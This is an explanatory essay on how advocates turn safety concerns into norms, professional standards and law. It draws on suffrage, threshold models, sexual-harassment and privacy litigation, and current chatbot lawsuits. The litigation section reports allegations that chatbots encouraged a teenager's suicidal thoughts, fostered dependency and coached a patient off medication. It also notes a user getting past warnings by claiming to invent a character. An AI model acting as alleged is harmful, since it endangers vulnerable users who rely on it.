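# How advocates turn contested safety concerns into law and industry practice

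## What norm entrepreneurs are and how new norms spread

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade others to adopt a new standard of acceptable behaviour. A standard example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, came to believe that armies should treat the wounded and the people nursing them as neutral, and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his allies had to persuade commanders to stop keeping captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. The first Geneva Convention then put the rule into a treaty. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) traces the protection of medical staff in war to this one man's efforts.

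Advocates of safety rules do much the same work as norm entrepreneurs, usually against people who doubt that the danger is real or think the remedy costs too much. A proposed safety rule is a contested safety norm as long as those who would have to follow it dispute whether it is needed, what it should require or what it would cost.

### Norms, commitments, standards and laws

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", such as doctors, states or chemical companies. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1996) defines norms more roughly, as social attitudes of approval and disapproval about what people ought and ought not to do. On either definition, a norm depends on other people's opinion, so it can exist even while people are breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States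 explaining why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if it recognised no norm against them.

A norm can be unwritten. A voluntary commitment is usually a written public promise that a firm or group of firms makes about its own conduct, and outsiders can do little about a breach except embarrass the firm. A professional standard is a written rule that a body of practitioners sets for its own field and can enforce by refusing a certificate or expelling a member. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state punishes breaches.

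The same rule can take all these forms in turn. In an invented but ordinary example, fitters in one factory start locking a machine's power switch in the off position before they repair it, each keeping the key in a pocket. Once they think badly of a colleague who skips the lock, the factory has a norm. The owner then makes a commitment by announcing that every plant in the group will do the same. An engineering association writes a standard that specifies the type of lock and who may hold a spare key, and insurers begin asking factories whether they follow it. Finally, a legislature makes it an offence to repair a machine without the lock. The wording becomes more exact at each step, and the power to punish a breach passes from workmates to the press, then to the association and insurers, then to government inspectors.

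That order isn't fixed. Sunstein observes that laws sometimes codify norms, and Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim argue in *Lawmakers as Norm Entrepreneurs* that a law can also produce a social norm where none existed. A rule can also lose its earlier forms as it gains new ones. If fitters lock the switch only on days when an inspector is due, the rule is a law but not a norm.

### From moral crusaders to norm cascades

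The American sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that someone always has to take the initiative in making the rules that turn some people into deviants. He called people who take this initiative moral entrepreneurs and divided them into those who create rules and those who enforce them. He described the typical rule creator as a crusading reformer, convinced of an evil and not very particular about how to end it. One of his cases was the US Marihuana Tax Act of 1937. In his account, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics publicised the wrongdoing it saw in marijuana use, enlisted other organisations and worked on public opinion until Congress passed the Act. A later critique, *Howard S. Becker, Outsiders*, points out that Americans worried about marijuana, and that states and localities regulated it, well before the date Becker gave. Research in this field risks crediting one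 campaigner with a change that was already under way.

Sunstein introduced the term norm entrepreneur in a 1995 lecture at the University of Chicago, published the next year, to help explain why norms that many people dislike can last for decades and then collapse in months. No single smoker can decide whether smoking looks daring or pitiful. Anyone who defies a norm suffers shame and a damaged reputation, so people comply in public with rules they dislike in private, and everybody overestimates how much support the rules have. Those who want change also face a free-rider problem, since whoever moves first takes the social penalty and the rest share the benefit. Sunstein argues that norm entrepreneurs overcome this problem by signalling their own commitment, building coalitions and reducing the penalty for defiance. Each new defector reduces it further for the next, a process Sunstein calls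 a norm bandwagon. At the tipping point, the people still keeping to the old norm are the ones who meet disapproval. A norm cascade is the rapid shift of a whole society to the new norm, and Sunstein cites the end of apartheid and the fall of Communism as examples.

The evidence Sunstein offers for the underlying psychology is much smaller in scale. The social psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars and arranged for some drivers to see a stranger pick up a discarded fast-food bag and bin it. Almost none of the drivers who saw this and noticed the flyer dropped it in the street, while more than a third of the others did. This is good evidence that people copy what they see, but it is far from enough to support a theory of revolutions.

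Sunstein also argues that beliefs about danger and norms about conduct reinforce each other. Where most people smoke, most people find it hard to believe that smoking is dangerous, and the norms about smoking shifted dramatically once beliefs about harm to bystanders changed. An advocate of a contested safety norm is therefore arguing about both the facts and what behavior is acceptable, and may find that good evidence persuades few people while the risky practice is still the norm.

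### The three stages of the norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink took the idea of a norm cascade from Sunstein and applied it to states. Their norm life cycle has three stages (emergence, cascade and internalisation), each with different people, motives and methods.

The actors in the emergence stage are norm entrepreneurs, who need an organisation to work from. Some build one, as Dunant did. Others use an existing body, whose staff and other business then shape the norm. Norms about fighting poverty met resistance inside the World Bank because its economists could not put numbers on many of the costs and benefits. Finnemore and Sikkink list empathy, altruism and belief in the idea as motives, but say that many norm entrepreneurs are acting on a new understanding of their own interests. Suffragists, for example, had to convince most women that the vote was worth having. Norm entrepreneurs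 work by persuasion, and much of that is finding the right name for the problem. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress until they renamed it mutilation and classed it as violence against women. Some norm entrepreneurs misbehave on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and went on hunger strike.

A cascade begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Those states, along with international organisations and the campaigners' networks, then socialise governments into the norm through praise, censure, constant monitoring and sometimes sanctions. Governments adopt it because they want to look legitimate, to belong or to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the word "contagion" for this process as too passive. After states signed the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped them teach soldiers the rules,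 and it collected and published reports of violations.

By the internalisation stage, hardly anyone is campaigning. Professions and bureaucracies sustain the norm through training and repetition, and people conform because the alternative does not occur to them. Few people now discuss whether women should vote, for example. This makes an internalised norm very powerful and hard to notice.

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never get past the first stage. Their theory is also about governments, whereas a company deciding whether to adopt a costly safety rule has to consider its competitors and shareholders. Applying the theory to companies is only an analogy, though a plausible one, since they built the theory partly on Sunstein's work about ordinary social life.

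### The evidence from women's suffrage

Their main quantitative case is women's suffrage. They date the campaign from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. They report that no country adopted it before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but that countries later did so without such pressure. The figures come from Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* and found that national political factors mattered less over the century and international links mattered more.

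This looks like a tenfold acceleration, from one adoption every four years to more than two a year, but part of it comes from the choice of starting date. No country let women vote for a national parliament before 1893. If the count starts then, the early rate roughly doubles and the acceleration is four- to fivefold, which is still large.

The date of the tipping point is less certain. In *Women & the Vote*, the political scientist Teele (2020) counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930, while Finnemore and Sikkink count twenty. Some of the difference may come from how they define a country, since Teele's early adopters include territories that the Soviet Union soon absorbed. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. Twenty was about a third of the states that existed in 1930, but thirty would be nearer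 half.

War is a rival explanation for the whole pattern. *How women really got the vote* (Oxford University Press, 2019), an essay that draws on Jad Adams's world history of suffrage, argues that enfranchisements clustered around the two world wars and later upheavals, when nations were redefining who belonged to them, and that campaigns helped but were not essential. Progress between the wars was slow and sporadic. This is hard to reconcile with a tipping point in 1930, because a cascade should have sped up in the 1930s, but the rush came with the Second World War and its aftermath. The essay also says that Norway enfranchised women before the Netherlands, although the Norwegian movement was feeble and the Dutch one massive, which contradicts the claim that no early adopter moved without strong pressure at home.

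Countries that adopted women's suffrage late may not have been imitating earlier adopters. Teele finds that in 28 percent of the countries that granted women's suffrage, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it. In the largest group, the 44 percent where some men already had the vote, Teele argues that reform came when politicians in tight contests expected women to vote for them and a strong movement gave them reason to think so. Those politicians could support suffrage to win votes without changing their minds about women. Teele does agree that an international consensus had a real influence after 1945.

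The suffrage record supports the claims that adoption sped up and that late adopters needed less pressure from their own citizens. It gives weak support to the exact date and the one-third rule, and it cannot separate the effect of imitation from the effects of war, empire and electoral advantage. It also covers only one norm, which succeeded, so it cannot show how often norms fail.

### Why a norm tips: ten firms and one gap

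Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars had no theory of why tipping happens or when to expect it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), had supplied a good part of one twenty years earlier. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter's example was a potential riot, but the reasoning applies to any yes-or-no choice whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others make it.

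Suppose ten firms are deciding whether to adopt a safety rule that costs money. Firm A will adopt it whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. Firm B will adopt it once one other firm has, firm C once two others have, and so on up to firm J, which waits for the other nine. When A adopts the rule, B follows, then C, and eventually all ten firms have it.

If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine firms' thresholds stay the same, A still adopts, but every other firm is waiting for at least two adopters. The spread stops at one firm, although the average threshold in the industry has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

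Let n be the number of firms that have adopted the rule so far and F(n) the number of firms whose threshold is n or lower. The next count is F(n), and the spread stops when F(n) = n. In the first industry, F(n) is n + 1 for every n below ten, so the count keeps climbing until all ten firms have adopted. In the second, F(1) = 1, so the spread stops at one firm. How far the rule spreads depends on where the gap in thresholds falls. If the firm with threshold 5 had moved to 6 instead, five firms would have adopted the rule and five would not.

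So nobody can infer the firms' attitudes from the result. An outsider would probably call the first industry responsible and the second reckless, even though they differ in only one firm out of ten. Granovetter gives the same warning about crowds.

The example is rather encouraging for a norm entrepreneur, who can restart a spread stuck at one firm without winning over the other nine. Lowering the threshold of either threshold-2 firm to 1 is enough. So is forcing any one firm to adopt, even J, the most reluctant. Two adopters then bring in two more, and the count goes to four, six, eight and ten. A court judgment against one company can affect a whole industry in this way. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a discouraging case in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. If every member of a group has a threshold of 1, nobody adopts, even though all of them are keen, because somebody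 has to go first.

Macy and Evtushenko also tested what happens when people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, each member's chance of acting rose as the number already acting approached and passed their threshold, and members could drop out again. A little randomness of this kind largely removed the extreme sensitivity to one missing threshold, because eventually someone acted before their threshold was reached. The effect grew with the size of the group. Such chance actions are less likely in an industry of ten firms than in a crowd of thousands, so Granovetter's original warning probably holds up better for small industries.

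Granovetter's model has no universal tipping share such as one-third, because the tipping point depends on how thresholds are distributed. The model also counts every adopter equally, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink stress that some matter more than others. Sixty states, about a third of the total, backed a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and by their count 124 had joined the treaty that December. France and Britain, for example, both made mines and came to support the ban between those dates. Granovetter also takes thresholds as given, but norm entrepreneurs work to change them.

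### Lobbyists, policy entrepreneurs and the question of merit

In *We Are All Entrepreneurs Now*, Pozen (2008) distinguishes the "entrepreneurs" of social science by what they try to change. Policy entrepreneurs promote new legislation or government action, while norm entrepreneurs want to change how society thinks or feels about an issue. The political scientist John Kingdon, who coined "policy entrepreneur" in 1984, described such people as advocates who invest time, money and reputation in a proposal and wait for a policy window, a short period when lawmakers are ready to act. Lobbyists try to influence officials' decisions for a client, and another client could hire them to argue the opposite.

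Finnemore and Sikkink describe norm entrepreneurs as careful calculators of means and ends who aim to change what other people want. This aim, rather than strategic skill, distinguishes them from lobbyists and policy entrepreneurs. If a safety law passes but every firm evades it with a clear conscience, the lobbyist hired to get it passed has succeeded and the policy entrepreneur has a law, though a disappointing one, but the norm entrepreneur has failed. In practice one person may fill all three roles, and Pozen notes that scholars have classified Martin Luther King as four kinds of entrepreneur at once.

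The term "norm entrepreneur" is neutral about whether the norm is good. Finnemore and Sikkink remark that, by definition, there are no bad norms from the standpoint of those who promote them, and they give slavery and racial superiority as norms that once had sincere believers. Teele records that women in many countries ran large organisations against women's suffrage, and they too were campaigning for a view of proper conduct. People who campaign against a safety rule because they think it useless or harmful are also norm entrepreneurs. Calling a rule's advocate a norm entrepreneur does not show whether the rule would save anyone.

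### Two norms for artificial intelligence

Two contested safety norms now concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. One is that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The other is that companies should report incidents in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. People who accept both norms in principle still argue about who should run the tests, what result should hold back a release, which events count as incidents and who gets to read the reports. Because there are few frontier developers, they are more like the ten firms than Granovetter's crowd, and one company's threshold for adopting a norm can matter a great deal.

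## Turning a harm into a legal claim

Advocates who cannot persuade a company to change its conduct can sometimes sue it or help someone else sue. A judge can order the company to change, and its competitors may then follow. But judges decide cases under existing rules, and an injury that people have only recently begun to discuss rarely fits those rules well.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

The standard account of how an experience becomes a legal dispute is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981). It begins with injuries that the victims have not noticed. Naming is the step at which a person recognises an experience as harmful. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only when the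 workers began to see their condition as a problem.

Blaming comes next, when the worker holds the employer or the insulation maker at fault and believes that something might be done about it. Complaining about the weather isn't blaming, because nobody is at fault. Claiming means telling the person or firm responsible and asking for a remedy. If the firm refuses, offers less or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

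Most injuries never become legal claims, and Felstiner and colleagues suspect that the critical step is naming, or recognising that one has been injured. Naming is hard to study because asking shipyard workers about their symptoms may change what they notice. The researchers suggest using aggregate figures instead. Suppose 30 percent of the people exposed to some dose of radiation will develop cancer but only 10 percent know they are ill. If schooling has no effect on who gets the cancer, and those who know have had more schooling than the rest, then schooling probably helps people recognise the illness. In that case, free lawyers and cheaper courts would mostly help people who had already recognised their injuries, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

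None of these steps requires a lawyer, because a worker can demand money from a shipyard without citing any law. If the shipyard refuses, the worker's lawyer has to find a legal category, such as negligence or breach of contract, and persuade a judge to extend it to cover the injury. Norm entrepreneurs do much of their work at the start and end of this sequence, when they give victims a name for what happened and give judges a category for it. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, which draws on 572 articles that use or cite the framework, describes people moving back and forth between the steps.

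### How sexual harassment got its name

In the early 1970s, American women had no common term for a boss's demands for sex. Carmita Wood resigned as an administrative assistant at Cornell University after the stress of fending off a professor's advances made her ill. The authorities then refused her unemployment compensation.

*How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) describes what happened when Wood took her problem to a women's programme at the university. Lin Farley was teaching a course there on women and work. She and her students had already discovered, by comparing experiences in class, that every one of them had quit or lost a job because of men's behaviour. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, coined the term "sexual harassment" while preparing publicity for a public meeting. The meeting, on 4 May 1975, drew 275 women,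 and about twenty testified. The next year another new group, the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's organisations. Every group that answered had taken calls about sexual coercion at work, and none had a programme to help.

Before the term "sexual harassment" was coined, women whose bosses had fired them for refusing sex were already suing under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate on grounds including race and sex. Three of the plaintiffs in the six leading cases were Black women: Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller. Barnes and Williams worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and Barnes and Miller initially complained of both race and sex discrimination. Baker argues that their knowledge of how the law treated racial abuse helped them see sexual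 demands as discrimination too.

### Five defeats and two appeals

Between August 1974 and November 1976, six federal trial courts issued written opinions on whether Title VII covered sexual harassment, and five ruled that it did not. Those five judges saw harassment as a private matter. The judge in Barnes's case reasoned that her supervisor had punished her for refusing an affair, not for being a woman. An Arizona judge attributed a supervisor's advances to a personal "proclivity" and worried that any flirtation at work could end in federal court. The New Jersey judge who dismissed Adrienne Tomkins's case thought the country would need 4,000 federal trial judges instead of about 400 if courts allowed such claims. The exception was Judge Charles Richey, who ruled for Williams in April 1976 because her supervisor had imposed a condition on women that he did not impose on men. Editorial writers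 around the country mocked his decision.

In July 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington revived Barnes's case. Judge Spottswood Robinson, a former leader of the civil rights movement, reasoned that the supervisor would never have propositioned Barnes if she had not been a woman. Her sex was therefore one cause of what she lost, even if her refusal was another. In November the appeals court in Philadelphia revived Tomkins's case. Two public interest organisations and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had filed supporting briefs. Tomkins's lawyer, Nadine Taub, packed the courtroom with students to show the judges how much the issue mattered to women. Tomkins eventually settled for $20,000, according to Smith College.

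Baker gives activists' publicity part of the credit for the reversals, but its timing limits how much it could have contributed. The biggest burst of coverage followed a second public meeting, in New York, and a cover story in *Ms.* magazine, both in the autumn of 1977, after the Barnes ruling. The smaller campaign of 1975 was early enough to have influenced the reversals, although Robinson could have reached the same result with a causation test judges already used in other discrimination cases.

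### MacKinnon, the guidelines and the Supreme Court

Catharine MacKinnon supplied a theory of why the legal claim belonged under discrimination law. Many people also credit her with the claim itself, but she cannot have invented it, since Barnes and others had already filed theirs. In 1975 she was a law student and one of the few people to answer Sauvigné's letters to women lawyers seeking cases. Her book *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* appeared in 1979, after the first appeals, although drafts had circulated earlier.

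One way to detect discrimination is to compare a woman with a man in the same position and ask whether the employer treated them differently. MacKinnon argued that harassment could meet this test, but she preferred to ask whether a practice helps keep women in an inferior position. Most women worked in low-paid jobs under men who could fire them. She argued that this arrangement made a supervisor's sexual demands hard to refuse, and that the demands helped preserve it. She also distinguished two kinds of harassment. In quid pro quo harassment, a supervisor makes a job or promotion depend on sex. In the other kind, which lawyers came to call a hostile environment, the woman keeps her job and pay, but sexual pressure makes her working conditions worse.

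The EEOC covered both kinds in the guidelines it issued in 1980. Unwelcome sexual conduct counted as harassment if submitting to it was a condition of employment, or if the employer based job decisions on the employee's response. Conduct also counted if its purpose or effect was to interfere unreasonably with the employee's work or to create an intimidating, hostile or offensive environment. The guidelines did not bind judges but gave them a definition to quote. The Washington appeals court relied on them in 1981 when it held that a hostile environment was illegal even if the woman had lost no pay or promotion.

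The Supreme Court took up the point when Mechelle Vinson said that her supervisor at a Washington bank had raped her over two and a half years. The bank had promoted her on merit, so its lawyers argued that she had suffered no economic loss and that Title VII did not apply. MacKinnon was Vinson's co-counsel and wrote the brief, as Signs' *Ask a Feminist* recounts. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), all nine justices agreed that Vinson had a claim. The Court held that harassment violates Title VII if it is severe or pervasive enough to alter a woman's working conditions. Courts should ask whether she welcomed the advances, since a woman may give in to advances she does not want. The justices drew on the EEOC's guidelines and an earlier ruling about ethnic discrimination in a workplace. They left largely unsettled when an employer is liable for a supervisor's conduct, and many companies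 responded by setting up grievance procedures.

### Why the discrimination category worked

A woman whose boss assaulted her could also go to the police or sue him for battery. MacKinnon (2007), in *Directions in Sexual Harassment Law*, argues that criminal and tort law both date from a time when women could neither vote nor practise law, and that neither fits the realities of women's inequality as a group. Under discrimination law, it was relevant that supervisors did the same thing to many women.

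Title VII also had practical advantages over a battery claim. Battery requires physical contact, so it did not cover threats or propositions. The supervisor might have little money, and the company could argue that he had acted for his own purposes. Title VII applied to the employer, which controlled the job and could give it back. A federal agency received complaints under the law, and plaintiffs could cite a decade of race discrimination cases where courts had already settled many of the arguments.

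MacKinnon also makes the larger claim that without the equality framing, neither Anita Hill's 1991 testimony about Clarence Thomas nor Paula Jones's suit against Bill Clinton would have had such political force. Nobody can test that. Complaints to the EEOC and local agencies did rise sharply after Hill testified, although she had not sued anyone, as Felstiner and colleagues would expect if naming determines how many people claim. But in November 1991 Congress also allowed Title VII harassment plaintiffs to claim compensatory damages for the first time, so some of the rise probably reflects the larger sums available.

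### What the category left out

Bringing sexual harassment claims under Title VII also limited them. The Act covers only employers with at least fifteen workers, and until 1991 a woman who had lost no wages could win her case and receive no damages. A supervisor who propositions men and women alike may not be discriminating, as Robinson conceded in the Barnes opinion. Robert Bork, then an appeals judge, made the same point in Vinson's case before it reached the Supreme Court, and thought it awkward to classify sexual advances as discrimination.

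The political theorist Ellen Frankel Paul developed this objection in *Sexual Harassment as Sex Discrimination* (1990). Paul argued that harassment is a wrong one person does to another, whatever the victim's sex, and proposed making it a new tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. MacKinnon answers that harassers do target people because they are women or men, and that victims can more easily prove their claims when the law recognises this. Paul's tort would cover harassers who target both sexes, but it would not recognise the pattern of targeting people because of their sex, which is much of the reason for holding employers responsible.

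The legal scholar Vicki Schultz argued in *Reconceptualizing Sexual Harassment* (1998) that the prevailing theory drew too much attention to sex. Men who want to keep women out of a trade may sabotage their work or refuse to train them. Judges who thought of harassment as sexual advances often disregarded such acts, or considered them separately and found each too minor to matter. Schultz's objection to MacKinnon's theory is stronger than Paul's because it concerns the unequal working conditions that MacKinnon most wanted to change.

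Other critics thought the movement paid too little attention to differences among women. Freada Klein, who helped found the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, faulted Farley's 1978 book *Sexual Shakedown* for blaming patriarchy alone and leaving out class and race. The legal scholar Elvia Arriola later found class and race biases in the law itself. Members of Klein's group also doubted that American courts could do much. Farley had wanted more than damages for individuals, and believed that women would not get equal pay or fair promotion until people understood what harassment did to the workforce as a whole, as the historian Alice Kessler-Harris recalls in *The Long History of Workplace Sexual Harassment* (Jacobin, 2018).

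MacKinnon came to think that judges were neglecting the equality theory, and she complained that they asked how bad the conduct was instead of whether it was unequal. By 2007 several appeals courts required harassment to be both severe and pervasive, although the Supreme Court required only one or the other. In one case she cites, the court found it insufficient that a supervisor had stroked a woman's leg, grabbed her buttocks on another occasion and twice asked her out.

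### A claim that scholars wrote first

Unlike the theory behind the harassment suits, the theory of a right to privacy came before the lawsuits. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers who had no client, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review* in December 1890. They were alarmed by newspaper gossip and by cameras quick enough to photograph people without their consent. American courts recognised no general right against either.

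Warren and Brandeis drew on older cases about unpublished letters and manuscripts. In one, an English court had stopped a publisher from describing private etchings by Queen Victoria and Prince Albert. Judges explained such rulings as protecting property or punishing a breach of confidence, but a letter may have no value as property, and a stranger who photographs someone breaks no confidence. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the judges had really been protecting a person's right "to be let alone", and that the same right should cover photographs and gossip.

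New York's highest court refused to recognize a right of privacy in 1902. A flour company had printed Abigail Roberson's portrait on thousands of posters without asking her, and the majority found no precedent for such a right. The state legislature responded the next year by banning the commercial use of a person's name or picture without written consent. In 1905 Georgia's supreme court became the first state high court to accept the right, in a suit by an artist whose photograph an insurance company had used in an advertisement.

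The privacy claim took fifteen years to get from the article to acceptance by a high court, whereas the harassment claim took three to get from its first trial-court defeat to an appellate win. The main reason was probably Title VII, since the judges in the harassment cases had to decide what an existing statute covered. Warren and Brandeis offered only an analogy, and a cautious court could leave new rights to the legislature. Their claim also changed once people brought it to court. Both early cases concerned advertising, whereas Warren and Brandeis had worried mainly about gossip, and American law still gives people little protection against gossip that is true.

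### Chatbots as defective products

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. When his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his phone, they found months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, many of them about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. The conversations led them to blame OpenAI for his death, and they sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

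Megan Garcia had already filed a federal lawsuit in Florida against Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, and against its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at age 14, after he became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that both families are applying established doctrines to a new situation. To win on negligence, they must show that the company fell below the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a reasonable firm. Under strict product liability, they don't have to prove carelessness, only that the company sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

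One large obstacle to this theory is that American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a guidebook. The judges would not hold the publisher strictly liable for defective information. Plaintiffs' lawyers have therefore learned to base claims on a product's design. In 2021 the same appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons had died in a high-speed crash. The claim did not depend on the content of anyone's messages.

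The chatbot plaintiffs describe design choices in the same way. The Raines say that OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, and that it gave the model a humanlike manner that made users dependent. They also say that the company's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to a chatbot memory that captures a psychiatric profile of a child.

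### Free speech, immunity and misuse

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit on free-speech grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* describes the company's two main arguments. The first was that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The second was that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive the chatbot's words.

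On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, though she did dismiss a claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress on purpose. Futurism reported that she wrote the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind these chatbots.) Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she also held that the app was a product so long as the defect lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it.

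A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the case may go on. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group whose director was Garcia's co-counsel, called the decision historic, but Conway had said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. She also left the company free to assert its users' First Amendment rights. The free-speech group FIRE complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the issue a cursory analysis. The law professor Eric Goldman, who is sceptical about the whole line of litigation, expects the ruling to attract more suits and warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind may offer plaintiffs false hope. According to news reports, Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so an appeals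 court will probably never review Conway's decision.

Platform immunity looks like a weaker defence for chatbot companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects an online service from liability as the publisher of information that others provide, so people can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. But a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. The company could argue that the model draws on other people's text, but Section 230 does not protect a firm that is even partly responsible for creating the content. Character Technologies did not base its motion on Section 230.

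OpenAI's main answer to the Raines is about causation. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got round its warnings by pretending to be inventing a character. OpenAI could still use this defence even if every court agreed that a chatbot is a product and that its output is not protected speech.

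### Where the suits stand in late 2026

Families bring most of the private suits, and a few organisations represent many of them. In November 2025 Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) raised the possibility of a mass tort, in which many people bring similar claims against one defendant. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The cases remain separate but share pretrial proceedings in San Francisco. All allege that GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, was defective.

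A newer suit uses OpenAI's own published rules as evidence against it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had planned her withdrawal from her medication. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their argument relies on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. The Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the family's lawyers wrote. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since discontinued the model. If the argument succeeds, other companies may publish less, because their voluntary statements could also be used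 against them.

OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Survivors and victims' families are suing the company in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. One widow's lawyers say that the chatbot failed to connect the signs of an attack, or that OpenAI never designed it to recognise one. In September OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It added the argument that ChatGPT is not a product in October (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). These plaintiffs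 have a harder case than Garcia under Conway's distinction, since part of their complaint is about information that ChatGPT supplied.

State governments have found a way to avoid the product question. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main charge is that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Much of this repeats the states' earlier claims against Meta, which settled in August. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the approach as using consumer-protection law against the design of AI. A state that sues over deceptive marketing can build its case on what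 the company told customers, without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

The attorneys general can challenge a company's conduct before it causes an injury, which matters for severe risks that have not yet materialised. A private plaintiff needs an injury, so cannot sue over a cyberattack that a model might one day assist. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of rushing out successive models with insufficient safety testing. They also cite the company's own admissions about AI agents, programs that act on a computer with little supervision, that had behaved in unintended ways. Iowa has added a separate count over how OpenAI tested such agents.

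## Turning a safety practice into a professional standard

To decide whether someone was careless, a court needs to know what a careful person would have done, and it often asks people who do the same work. A profession that writes down its own safety rules can therefore affect future lawsuits.

In October 1986, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted detailed professional standards for monitoring unconscious patients, although no statute required it to. By 1990, insurers in at least eight states were charging less to anaesthetists who followed such standards.

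### Counting mistakes

Earlier researchers had mostly studied anaesthetic safety by counting deaths. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, studied the mistakes that could lead to them, including those that someone caught in time. He told Mass General that the idea came from a NATO-sponsored conference in 1973, where someone suggested the critical-incident technique. In this method, developed in aviation and other fields, investigators ask practitioners to describe events that caused harm or could have, and then look for patterns.

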